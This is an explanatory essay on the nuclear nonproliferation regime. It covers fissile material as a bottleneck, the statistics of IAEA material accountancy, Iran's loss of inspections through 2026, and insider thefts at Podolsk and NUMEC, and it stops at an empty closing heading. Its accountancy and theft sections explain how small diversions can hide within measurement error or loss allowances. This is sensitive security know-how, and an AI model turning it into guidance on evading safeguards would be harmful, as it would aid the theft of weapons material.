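# Watching People and Guarding Fissile Material in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime

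## Why fissile material is the bottleneck, and the claim that people were left alone

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to non-state groups. Since 1945 governments have built up treaties, inspections, trade rules and intelligence work for this purpose, together called the nonproliferation regime. Much of the regime concerns fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction a nuclear bomb needs. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one. Many people credit that record to the scarcity of fissile material, and they draw the hopeful lesson that a government can contain a dangerous technology by guarding a scarce material while leaving its citizens alone.

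### Why the material is hard to get

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a suitable heavy atom, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split neighbouring nuclei. If each split causes more than one other, the reaction grows explosively. Only a few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in weight but have nearly identical chemistry) do this readily enough for a weapon, and the most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Usable plutonium does not occur in nature. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore has to produce the material or get it from someone who has.

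One way to produce fissile material is enrichment, which raises the share of U-235 in uranium. U-235 and U-238 are almost identical chemically, so engineers separate them using their difference in mass, which is about 1%. Most enrichment today uses gas centrifuges, machines that spin a uranium gas at high speed, according to *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025). A single centrifuge separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through many of them. Uranium with more than 20% U-235 counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

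The plutonium route starts in a nuclear reactor, where some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. This separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the route requires both a reactor and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel.

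A bomb needs only a small amount of fissile material, but making it takes an enormous industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, takes 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which a first bomb cannot be ruled out. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 80% of spending in the American wartime programme that built the first bombs went to plants that made fissile material, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The table behind those shares, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, lists $512 million for one enrichment plant and $74 million for Los Alamos, out of a total of $1.89 billion. A later programme would not have to repeat this spending exactly, since the Americans built several kinds of plant at once in case one failed.

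Half a century later, Chesney (1997) saw the same order of difficulty in *National Insecurity*, a law-review article on nuclear terrorism. The knowledge needed for a simple bomb had by then been published. Chesney cites an estimate from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that building one would cost less than $1 million, which almost certainly excludes the cost of making the fissile material.

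Fissile material is the bottleneck, but producing it also takes experienced people. As Wellerstein points out, the official American account of 1945 disclosed a lot of physics, because physicists everywhere already knew it or could work it out. It left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how of the production plants. That was the hard part, and much of it was skill that particular people had.

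### From uranium ore to a treaty

Proposals to control the material date from 1945, when a group of Manhattan Project scientists wrote the Franck Report. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) recounts, the report proposed rationing uranium ore as perhaps the simplest form of control, with an international check on what became of it. The following year, a board of consultants to the US State Department developed the idea at length in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The board was reassured that uranium was indispensable, and wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron would do. The problem was limited because only uranium (and, with its help, thorium) would work.

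Despite the boundaries, these same consultants unanimously rejected, as a basis for security, an arrangement in which nations run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. The opening section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, on Atomic Archive, gives their reasons. No control at any single point between ore and weapon would be reliable enough. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check accounts and instruments but also "individuals personally", whatever their rank. The inspectors would also need to know where scientists and many technologists were working, and probably students too. A later section of the report, also on Atomic Archive, proposes an international agency that would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, so that inspectors would have much less to look for.

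That agency was never created. The United States put a modified version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union would not accept it. The system governments eventually built looks rather like the one the consultants had rejected, and it has three main institutions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep nuclear weapons for the time being but commits them to work towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

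The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in Vienna in 1957, applies safeguards, which are the measurements, reports and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors mostly compare a plant's records with the material physically there.

Exporting governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its members agree on which nuclear goods they will license for export and on what conditions. The agreement is political and has legal force in a country only once its government writes it into national rules.

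All three appear to deal with governments, sites and goods, and they have had some success. The Carnegie Endowment's plan for "universal compliance" with nonproliferation rules listed twenty-three countries with nuclear weapons or some interest in them in the 1960s, and ten with weapons or suspected programmes in 2004. The comparison somewhat overstates the regime's success, because the earlier list includes countries that had only discussed acquiring weapons. Still, many more countries gave up weapons programmes after 1968 than began them.

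### The claim at its strongest

Nobody can make a nuclear explosion without fissile material, which has to be produced through a large industrial effort that is expensive, takes years and is hard to hide. The product is a metal that its owner can weigh, count and lock up. Hardly anyone needs it in daily life, so the public gives up almost nothing when governments restrict it. It seems to follow that a government in control of the material has no need to know what its citizens read, whom they meet or what they want, since without the material a student could study bomb design every evening and be no danger to anyone.

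In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2004), the political scientist Graham Allison called fissile material a "strategic choke point" and the fact that a bomb requires it "a happy fact of physics". He argued for preventing new production and locking up existing material as securely as the gold at Fort Knox. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Belfer Center book he was then presenting, he reduced the argument to a slogan: "No fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism."

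Chesney reaches the same conclusion by elimination. A nuclear terrorist needs technical knowledge, money, equipment, transport, willpower, credibility and fissile material. The knowledge is public, the money and equipment are within reach, a bomb fits in an ordinary vehicle, no penalty will deter everybody, and a sample of the material would make any threat credible. Fissile material is therefore the only requirement that a government can realistically deny. Chesney also comes close to the claim that people were left alone. He argues that trying to identify likely perpetrators in advance is unwise because there is no single terrorist mindset to look for, and that governments should prefer "untargeted prevention", which makes a necessary step harder for everyone.

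More recently, the physicist Michael Nielsen relied on the same belief in passing. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he remarks that we are fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and that the nonproliferation treaty controls its distribution.

These writers argue that the material is the best place to intervene, not that governments can ignore people. Chesney's article has a section on theft by insiders, people with authorised access who misuse it, and he worries about unpaid soldiers and scientists in the former Soviet Union. Readers seem to infer for themselves that controlling the material makes watching people unnecessary.

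### "Easy nukes"

The step looks natural partly because of a thought experiment about a world without the bottleneck. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, instead discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could destroy a city if arranged in the right way.

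Bostrom then considers the possible responses. Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but persuading colleagues to stop publishing would mean telling them why, which would spread it. The government could close the physics departments, but some of the excluded students would eventually guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. It could confiscate the ingredients, but civilisation depends on metal, and broken glass would keep turning up everywhere for decades. The remaining option is to control people through paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

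The monitoring has to cover everybody because nobody knows beforehand who would commit mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the penalty. In a country of 100 million, that would be more than a hundred people, any of whom could destroy a city.

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, and that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. This is a fair objection to using "easy nukes" to argue for mass surveillance now, and Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. The objection is much weaker against comparing "easy nukes" with the real nuclear case to show how much the scarcity of fissile material matters.

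It is largely luck that fissile material is hard to produce. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000 if bought as electricity. A bomb is expensive because the material is difficult to produce, and technology can change that. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes the material easier to produce.

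But people are wrong to infer from all this that governments need not watch anyone when a weapon requires a scarce material. Even if Bostrom is right that they would have to watch everyone without such a material, they might still have to watch some people with one. Bostrom himself suggests a measure of this kind for technologies that only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse, which is to screen the people who apply to work there. The actual nuclear regime could fall anywhere between watching everyone and watching no one.

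### Stopping states and stopping thieves

Part of the confusion comes from treating two jobs as one. A state that wants a bomb can build its own plants, and it commands its own guards and police, so even the best vault won't stop it from using its own material. Outsiders have to catch it through inspections, refused exports or spying. They have some time because the plants are slow to build.

A thief or terrorist, by contrast, cannot build an enrichment plant, so he has to take material that someone else has made. His obstacles are locks, guards, bookkeeping and the honesty of the staff. If he succeeds, he skips the industrial effort that the chokepoint argument depends on. Chesney put Russia's stock in the mid-1990s at about 1,000 tonnes of HEU and 200 tonnes of plutonium. Twenty-five kilograms is one part in 40,000 of that HEU.

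Measures that keep states from acquiring nuclear weapons may do nothing to stop terrorists or traffickers. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear and Present Danger*, written within a year of the NPT's permanent extension in 1995, welcomed the extension but called the treaty "virtually irrelevant" to trafficking in stolen material. The Carnegie Endowment argued that the designers of the regime as a whole had states in mind and had not prepared for terrorists or private nuclear traders.

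Success is also hard to attribute in either case. *Nuclear Alarmism*, a Cato Institute chapter, treats fears of new nuclear states and nuclear terrorists as exaggerated. If that is even partly right, some bombs never appeared because nobody seriously tried to build them, and the controls deserve less credit.

### Five groups of people

Whether the regime left people alone depends on which people are meant. Watching people here means vetting, monitoring, restricting, recruiting or targeting particular individuals, as distinct from measuring material or inspecting sites. Any of five groups could be watched in this way.

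- Workers with access are the guards, technicians, soldiers and scientists who can physically reach nuclear material or weapons, or who know the secrets. Any insider comes from this group.
- Traders make, sell, ship or finance the equipment. The network around the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold bomb designs and machinery, drew on people in at least nine countries, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that many of its activities broke no existing law. It wanted the rules to reach individuals and companies for that reason.
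- Experts know how to produce the material or build a weapon, whether or not they have access to anything now. Osama bin Laden tried to recruit such people as well as to buy material, and met two senior Pakistani nuclear scientists, according to the Tobin Project's *Make America Safe*.
- Officials of suspect states order and run secret programmes. American policy moved towards this group after 2001, when the Bush administration, in the Carnegie Endowment's phrase, changed the focus "from 'what' to 'who'".
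- The general public is everyone else, the people whom Bostrom's imaginary government has to monitor.

The claim that nuclear control did not rely on watching people could be true of the general public but false of every other group. The boundaries between these groups are also unclear. The consultants of 1946 expected inspectors to keep track of students, and different people could class a physics student as a future expert or an ordinary citizen.

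## How inspectors count nuclear material, and what the count misses

The IAEA compares a plant's records with the material there, a process it calls "material accountancy". According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), this is the fundamental safeguards measure, and seals and cameras complement it. It is the part of the regime that comes closest to controlling material while leaving people alone.

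The handbook likens the work to financial accounting but warns that the two differ greatly. A bank can count its money exactly, but the staff of a plutonium plant have to measure their material, and every measurement is slightly wrong.

### Closing the books

The operator of a nuclear site divides it into material balance areas, which are zones drawn so that staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. A simple site may have one area, while a large plant may have several. Staff record each receipt and shipment, and the running total is called the book inventory.

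At intervals, often once a year, staff also list and measure everything that is physically in the area. The difference between what the books say a plant should hold and what staff measure there is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 38 kg. The recorded balance is then 102 kg. If staff find 101.2 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg. That 0.8 kg may be stuck in a pipe or stolen, or it may never have existed, because a scale read slightly high when the plutonium arrived.

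The operator reports its figures to a national authority, which passes them to the IAEA. Inspectors must allow for the possibility that the operator and the government are lying together, so besides checking the sums, they count containers, weigh some and take samples for analysis. They cannot remeasure everything, so they choose items at random.

Random checks work very well on separate, countable items. If a store holds 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a cheat who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. Inspectors who open 50 cans at random, and always recognise an empty one, have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the four. Reactors are similar because their fuel comes in large numbered assemblies. Plants that dissolve fuel or grind it to powder are harder to check, because the material is no longer in separate items that inspectors can count.

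### How much matters, and how soon

Since MUF is almost never zero, inspectors need a standard for when it matters. The IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members sets the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but does not define those terms. In 1977 a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for them, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, sets out these numbers and criticises most of them.

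A significant quantity, the planning figure already mentioned, is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, or 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These figures include some allowance for material lost in processing. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted the plutonium and HEU figures cut to about an eighth. They estimated that a highly capable designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. But they also estimated that a designer with low technical capability would need 6 kg for a 20-kiloton explosion, which is close to the IAEA's figure. The IAEA's plutonium figure therefore seems about right for a beginner but much too high for an experienced weapons laboratory.

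How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how fast a state could turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the rest of the bomb.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium or HEU in compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
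| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran accepts the estimate of 7–10 days, because Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A well-prepared state could therefore finish its parts before the month was up. Cochran adds that a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work, since the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write their report. In 2005 the agency inspected less often than its own goals required, because it lacked money and member states resisted.

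### A plant that handles eight tonnes

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is planned to take in 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of such fuel is plutonium, so roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. If the combined measurement error, as one standard deviation, were 1% of this, it would be 80 kg. That assumption is a little pessimistic, since Cochran puts the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1% of throughput.

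Even if nothing is missing, the MUF will be more than 80 kg from zero in about one year out of three. The inspectors therefore need an alarm level that ordinary error will seldom reach. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years, the level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

If someone removes plutonium, the measured MUF will scatter around the true loss with the same standard deviation of 80 kg. For the MUF to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, the true loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that level. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 260 kg.

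That is more than thirty significant quantities. A loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. To catch 8 kg reliably with a yearly balance, staff would have to measure 8 tonnes of plutonium with an error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03%.

Cochran concludes that a state could divert 8 kg without detection in about a month if it has a large reprocessing plant, or in a year if it has a pilot plant, unless an informer gives it away.

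Large discrepancies do occur. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF reached about 70 kg by 1994, almost nine significant quantities. The operator and the IAEA said that the plutonium had settled as dust inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where the plant processed it. They seem to have been right, because the discrepancy fell below 10 kg once the operator cleaned out the equipment. But the cleaning took until 1996, and until then nobody could have told from the records alone whether the plutonium was still in the glove boxes or gone.

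### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors need not wait for a yearly balance. With near-real-time accounting, instruments estimate the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, so staff can draw up a balance every few weeks or days. If the error stays at 1% of the plutonium that passes through, a monthly balance has an error of 6.7 kg, and inspectors can reliably detect a loss of about 22 kg. With a weekly balance, they could detect a loss of 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity.

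In practice, the improvement from shortening the balance period is smaller. The balance must also include the plutonium inside the equipment, and that amount does not shrink with the period. If the tanks hold 500 kg and staff can measure that to 1%, the opening and closing measurements each have an error of 5 kg, even if the balance covers a single day. Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. Inspectors who ran weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would expect two or three a year, so they would have to raise the alarm threshold.

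A patient cheat can also take eight kilograms over a year, or about 150 grams a week, which is a tenth of the weekly error in the best case. Inspectors can add up successive balances to look for a steady drift. This helps as long as the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel. Twelve independent monthly errors of 6.7 kg combine to about 23 kg, which lowers the detectable loss for the year from 260 kg to 76 kg. But an instrument with a faulty calibration is wrong in the same direction every month, so its errors accumulate.

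Containment and surveillance are a better answer to the 260 kg problem because they do not depend on more precise measurement. A seal on a container shows whether anybody has opened it since the last visit. Cameras record movements at doors and in storage halls, and radiation detectors can cover the few routes by which plutonium could leave a heavily shielded building. If a container's seal is intact, the inspector need not measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. A cheat then has to falsify the books and also get past the cameras. It is hard to say how much protection this adds, because nobody can calculate the chance that a camera will miss something as they can calculate the error of a scale.

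Monitoring also depends on the state leaving the equipment in place. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other devices that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and would not be able to restore it.

### A count without names

None of the terms in the MUF formula refers to a person, so a discrepancy of 20 kg looks the same whether a minister ordered the diversion, a technician stole the plutonium or a clerk copied a figure wrongly. Inspectors do not have to find out which of these happened. Their agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they only need to show that a state cannot account for its material.

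The IAEA therefore draws its conclusions about states. Each state runs and is responsible for its own accounting system, and if a guard sells plutonium to a smuggler, the national police have to catch him. Today's inspectors ask much less about individuals than the American consultants of 1946 expected, and governments might not admit inspectors who asked for more.

Inspectors do watch and question people to a limited extent. Cameras film the workers who walk past, and inspectors ask plant staff to explain discrepancies, but the purpose is to explain what happened to the material. This leaves a large gap in the defence against theft, because an employee can take a few grams at a time and each loss will be well within the measurement error.

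Accountancy supports the claim that a government can control the material without watching people, at least for fuel assemblies and sealed cans. The claim is much weaker for a large plant full of plutonium solution, where inspectors who rely on the yearly material balance can miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

### Material that is not on the books

Even a perfect count covers only material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member with safeguarded sites, had also been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, often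 at a day's notice.

Inspectors had meanwhile begun to wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who thought this had greatly improved the chance of detecting HEU production in a plant declared for low-enriched uranium. Finding an undeclared plant is harder, because a centrifuge plant leaks very little and needs little power or space. Miller estimated that a plant making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year needs less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres.

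The agency once planned inspections mainly plant by plant, but it now evaluates the state as a whole. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the procedure. Analysts list the paths by which a country could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate whether each path would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. Short paths and paths that involve sensitive material get higher detection targets. The analysts then choose inspections and other checks to meet those targets.

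The assessment takes knowledge into account because analysts must judge whether a country has the skills and industry to complete a path. They assess the country's capabilities but do not monitor individual engineers. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of inspections and other field checks stayed the same or fell.

### How much of the world the count covers

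As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol, according to the same report. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

Those totals include agreements of very different strength. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. The other eight are the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. In these eight states, the agency checks only what each government has agreed to submit. They hold most of the world's HEU and separated plutonium, so international inspectors never count most of the material that a thief might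 want.

The IAEA's strongest finding about a state is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This covers undeclared material too, and the agency draws it only for states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) cites the agency's report for 2025, in which 75 states had the broader conclusion and the agency was still evaluating another 63 with both agreements in force. Guinea and Somalia now also have both in force, bringing the total to 140 states.

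For most other states, the IAEA can conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It no longer draws even that conclusion for states that still have an outdated version of the simplified agreement for countries with little nuclear material. There were 13 such states in mid-2025, and they are a minor concern.

War has created more serious gaps. In Ukraine, the agency cannot verify some declared material, although it has found no sign of diversion. In Iran, it could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several sites.

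### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June. That day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors.

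The IAEA's last estimate, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg, and the remaining 8 kg is an estimate.

At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Enriching it to the 90% that weapons typically use is a short technical step. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in an interview that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

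No inspector is known to have seen Iran's highly enriched uranium (HEU) since June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says it cannot give the current size, composition or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium. In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency's timeliness goal for a significant quantity of HEU is one month. By November 2026, seventeen months had passed since inspectors were last known to have seen the material.

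Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed with the agency on inspection procedures in September but declared the agreement void in November. Inspectors could still visit sites that the bombing had spared, the IAEA (2026) told its board in March, but new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February had already stopped verification again. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. Its reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade.

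The agency's remaining evidence about the HEU is mostly satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that these images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran might have been moving the uranium or making repairs. The agency knows even less about the new enrichment plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended the inspectors' right to visit undeclared sites at short notice.

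Iran says it cannot resume normal inspections while the United States is threatening further attacks. Its officials also want any return of inspectors to be part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) replied for Britain, France, Germany and the United States that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason now keeping inspectors out. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

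Iran's fear is understandable, because if a state tells inspectors where its uranium is, people who want to bomb it may find out too. But if every threatened state could stop inspections, safeguards would fail in the countries where other governments most want them.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that the four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling". As of that meeting, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

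The IAEA knew to within a few kilograms what Iran had, and everyone could see when the inspections stopped, so measurement error has almost nothing to do with this failure. Safeguards are meant to detect diversion and to deter it through the risk of detection, but the agency cannot force its way in. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA about the offer and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns from inspections confidential.

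## Insider thefts that accounting did not catch

Accountancy depends on honest figures from plant staff. At a Russian plant in 1992, the engineer who weighed the uranium was also stealing it.

### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov had worked for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, an industrial town south of Moscow. Researchers at Luch were studying experimental reactors fuelled with HEU. Smirnov's duties included weighing the HEU, accounting for it and handing it out to research teams, as Camp explains in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*.

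Smirnov said in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the first name is wrong), that he "simply panicked" when Russian prices rose much faster than wages in 1992. He then read a newspaper story about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to do the same.

The plant allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3%, since some uranium always spills or sticks to equipment. Smirnov knew that a careful worker lost less than that, so he could take about 1% and stay within the allowance. He took 50 to 70 grams at a time while his colleagues were out smoking, and kept the uranium on his balcony. Camp puts the number of thefts at 25 to 30. The plant had no radiation detectors at its gates, and nobody searched his bag.

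Frontline dates the thefts from May to September, though Smirnov remembered them lasting three and a half months. He stopped when he thought he had taken as much as the thieves he had read about in the newspaper. Investigators later found that he had 1,538 grams of uranium enriched to about 90%. He hoped to sell it for up to $500, or two years' pay, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove.

Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, a survey of cases from the former Soviet Union, date Smirnov's arrest to 9 October 1992. He was at Podolsk station, taking the uranium to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he stopped to greet some neighbours who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked. The police came for the neighbours, took Smirnov in as well and wanted to see what was in his bag. A court gave him three years' probation. According to *Information on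 Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, on Atomic Archive, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both accounts, the police were not looking for uranium, and the plant did not know that any was missing.

More precise scales would not have caught Smirnov, because the 3% allowance was a choice by managers rather than a limit of the instruments. In effect, they had agreed not to investigate losses below it. Smirnov also did the weighing himself. He stole only about 6% of a significant quantity, and at his pace he would have needed more than five years to collect a whole one. Several thieves supplying the same buyer could have collected that much far sooner.

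Other Russian nuclear sites had problems like those at Luch. In *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, Mytsykov (1995) described Russian prosecutors' findings at nuclear plants, including about ten criminal cases in four years. At Mayak, a plant that handled tonnes of nuclear material, the normal loss ranged from 0.08% to 0.85%, a difference of 7.7 kg per tonne. At Chelyabinsk-70, a weapons laboratory, a storekeeper and an engineer stole 5.5 kg of uranium-238, which cannot fuel a bomb by itself, and the storekeeper also took platinum and tantalum. Investigators could not determine what was missing from the store because nobody had taken an inventory. In a test at another weapons site, guards failed to stop one in every two or three attempts to carry material past them.

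Camp thinks that gate checks and a rule against working alone with HEU, both of which involve watching the staff, would probably have exposed or stopped Smirnov.

### Apollo, Pennsylvania

A much larger quantity of HEU went missing in the United States in the 1960s, and nobody has established whether anyone stole it. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) leased HEU from the US Atomic Energy Commission and made it into reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, partly for the Navy. Its founder and president, Zalman Shapiro, was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine.

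A routine inventory in early 1965 found a shortage, and the commission sent its own accountants to supervise a second one. According to Mattson in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents, the commission had calculated by April 1966 that 178 kg of U-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. Known kinds of processing loss explained all but 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities. By the end of that year the plant's total losses had reached about 260 kg, or 1.2% of the U-235 it had received, which would have been well within the allowance at Luch.

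The accounts did reveal a shortage at NUMEC, but only after years of operation, and they could not show the cause. The commission used its accounting system partly to bill companies for uranium they lost, and NUMEC had already paid up to $1 million. In February 1966 the commission's staff warned that the system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion.

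Investigators were slow to look at the people at NUMEC. The company had a joint venture with Israel's atomic energy commission, and in June 1966 FBI agents asked Shapiro about his Israeli contacts to see whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but they did not ask about the missing uranium. In April 1968 the director of the CIA requested an investigation of Shapiro's ties to Israel, and the FBI tapped his telephones without a warrant and interviewed NUMEC employees.

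The agents found that Shapiro was in regular touch with Israeli officials, several of them from the intelligence services. Four Israelis with intelligence connections visited the plant in September 1968. Two months later, Shapiro and other American scientists and engineers met the Israeli embassy's scientific counsellor at his home. Shapiro said they had discussed how to help Israel with technical problems. Some employees voiced suspicions, but none could say where the uranium had gone.

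In 1969 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, decided that more investigation was unlikely to produce stronger evidence. He thought the only effective precaution was to end Shapiro's access to secrets and sensitive material, but the commission took no action. Shapiro, who died in 2016, denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him.

Later evidence is mixed. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in spring 1965 he had seen workers loading HEU canisters onto a truck, with a shipping order for Israel. He was recalling events from fifteen years earlier and was in a dispute with the plant's owner. Charles Keller, who had led the outside oversight of the plant's accounts, thought sloppy work was the most likely explanation. But he added that he would rely on just that kind of sloppy handling and bookkeeping if he wanted to steal uranium.

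The most serious evidence is uranium the CIA reportedly found near Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. According to Mattson, it was 97.7% enriched, a grade the United States made only for naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed. The HEU the United States had legally exported to Israel was 93% enriched. If the 97.7% figure is right, the uranium is hard to explain without a diversion from the naval fuel supply. But the CIA has not released the analysis, and in 1978 it told the nuclear regulator that it had "no hard evidence".

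Workers dismantling the plant recovered 95 kg of U-235 and estimated that another 31 kg was in the walls and floors, which left 337 kg missing from two decades of operation. Thomas (2017) notes in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* that some of it may be in a nearby nuclear waste dump.

Mattson considers the evidence for a diversion strong but not conclusive. That seems fair if the 97.7% figure is correct, but otherwise it seems to overstate the evidence. The surveillance adds little to that evidence, because it began three years after the shortage was discovered, and an honest businessman with an Israeli partner would also have had Israeli contacts.

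### The trafficking figures

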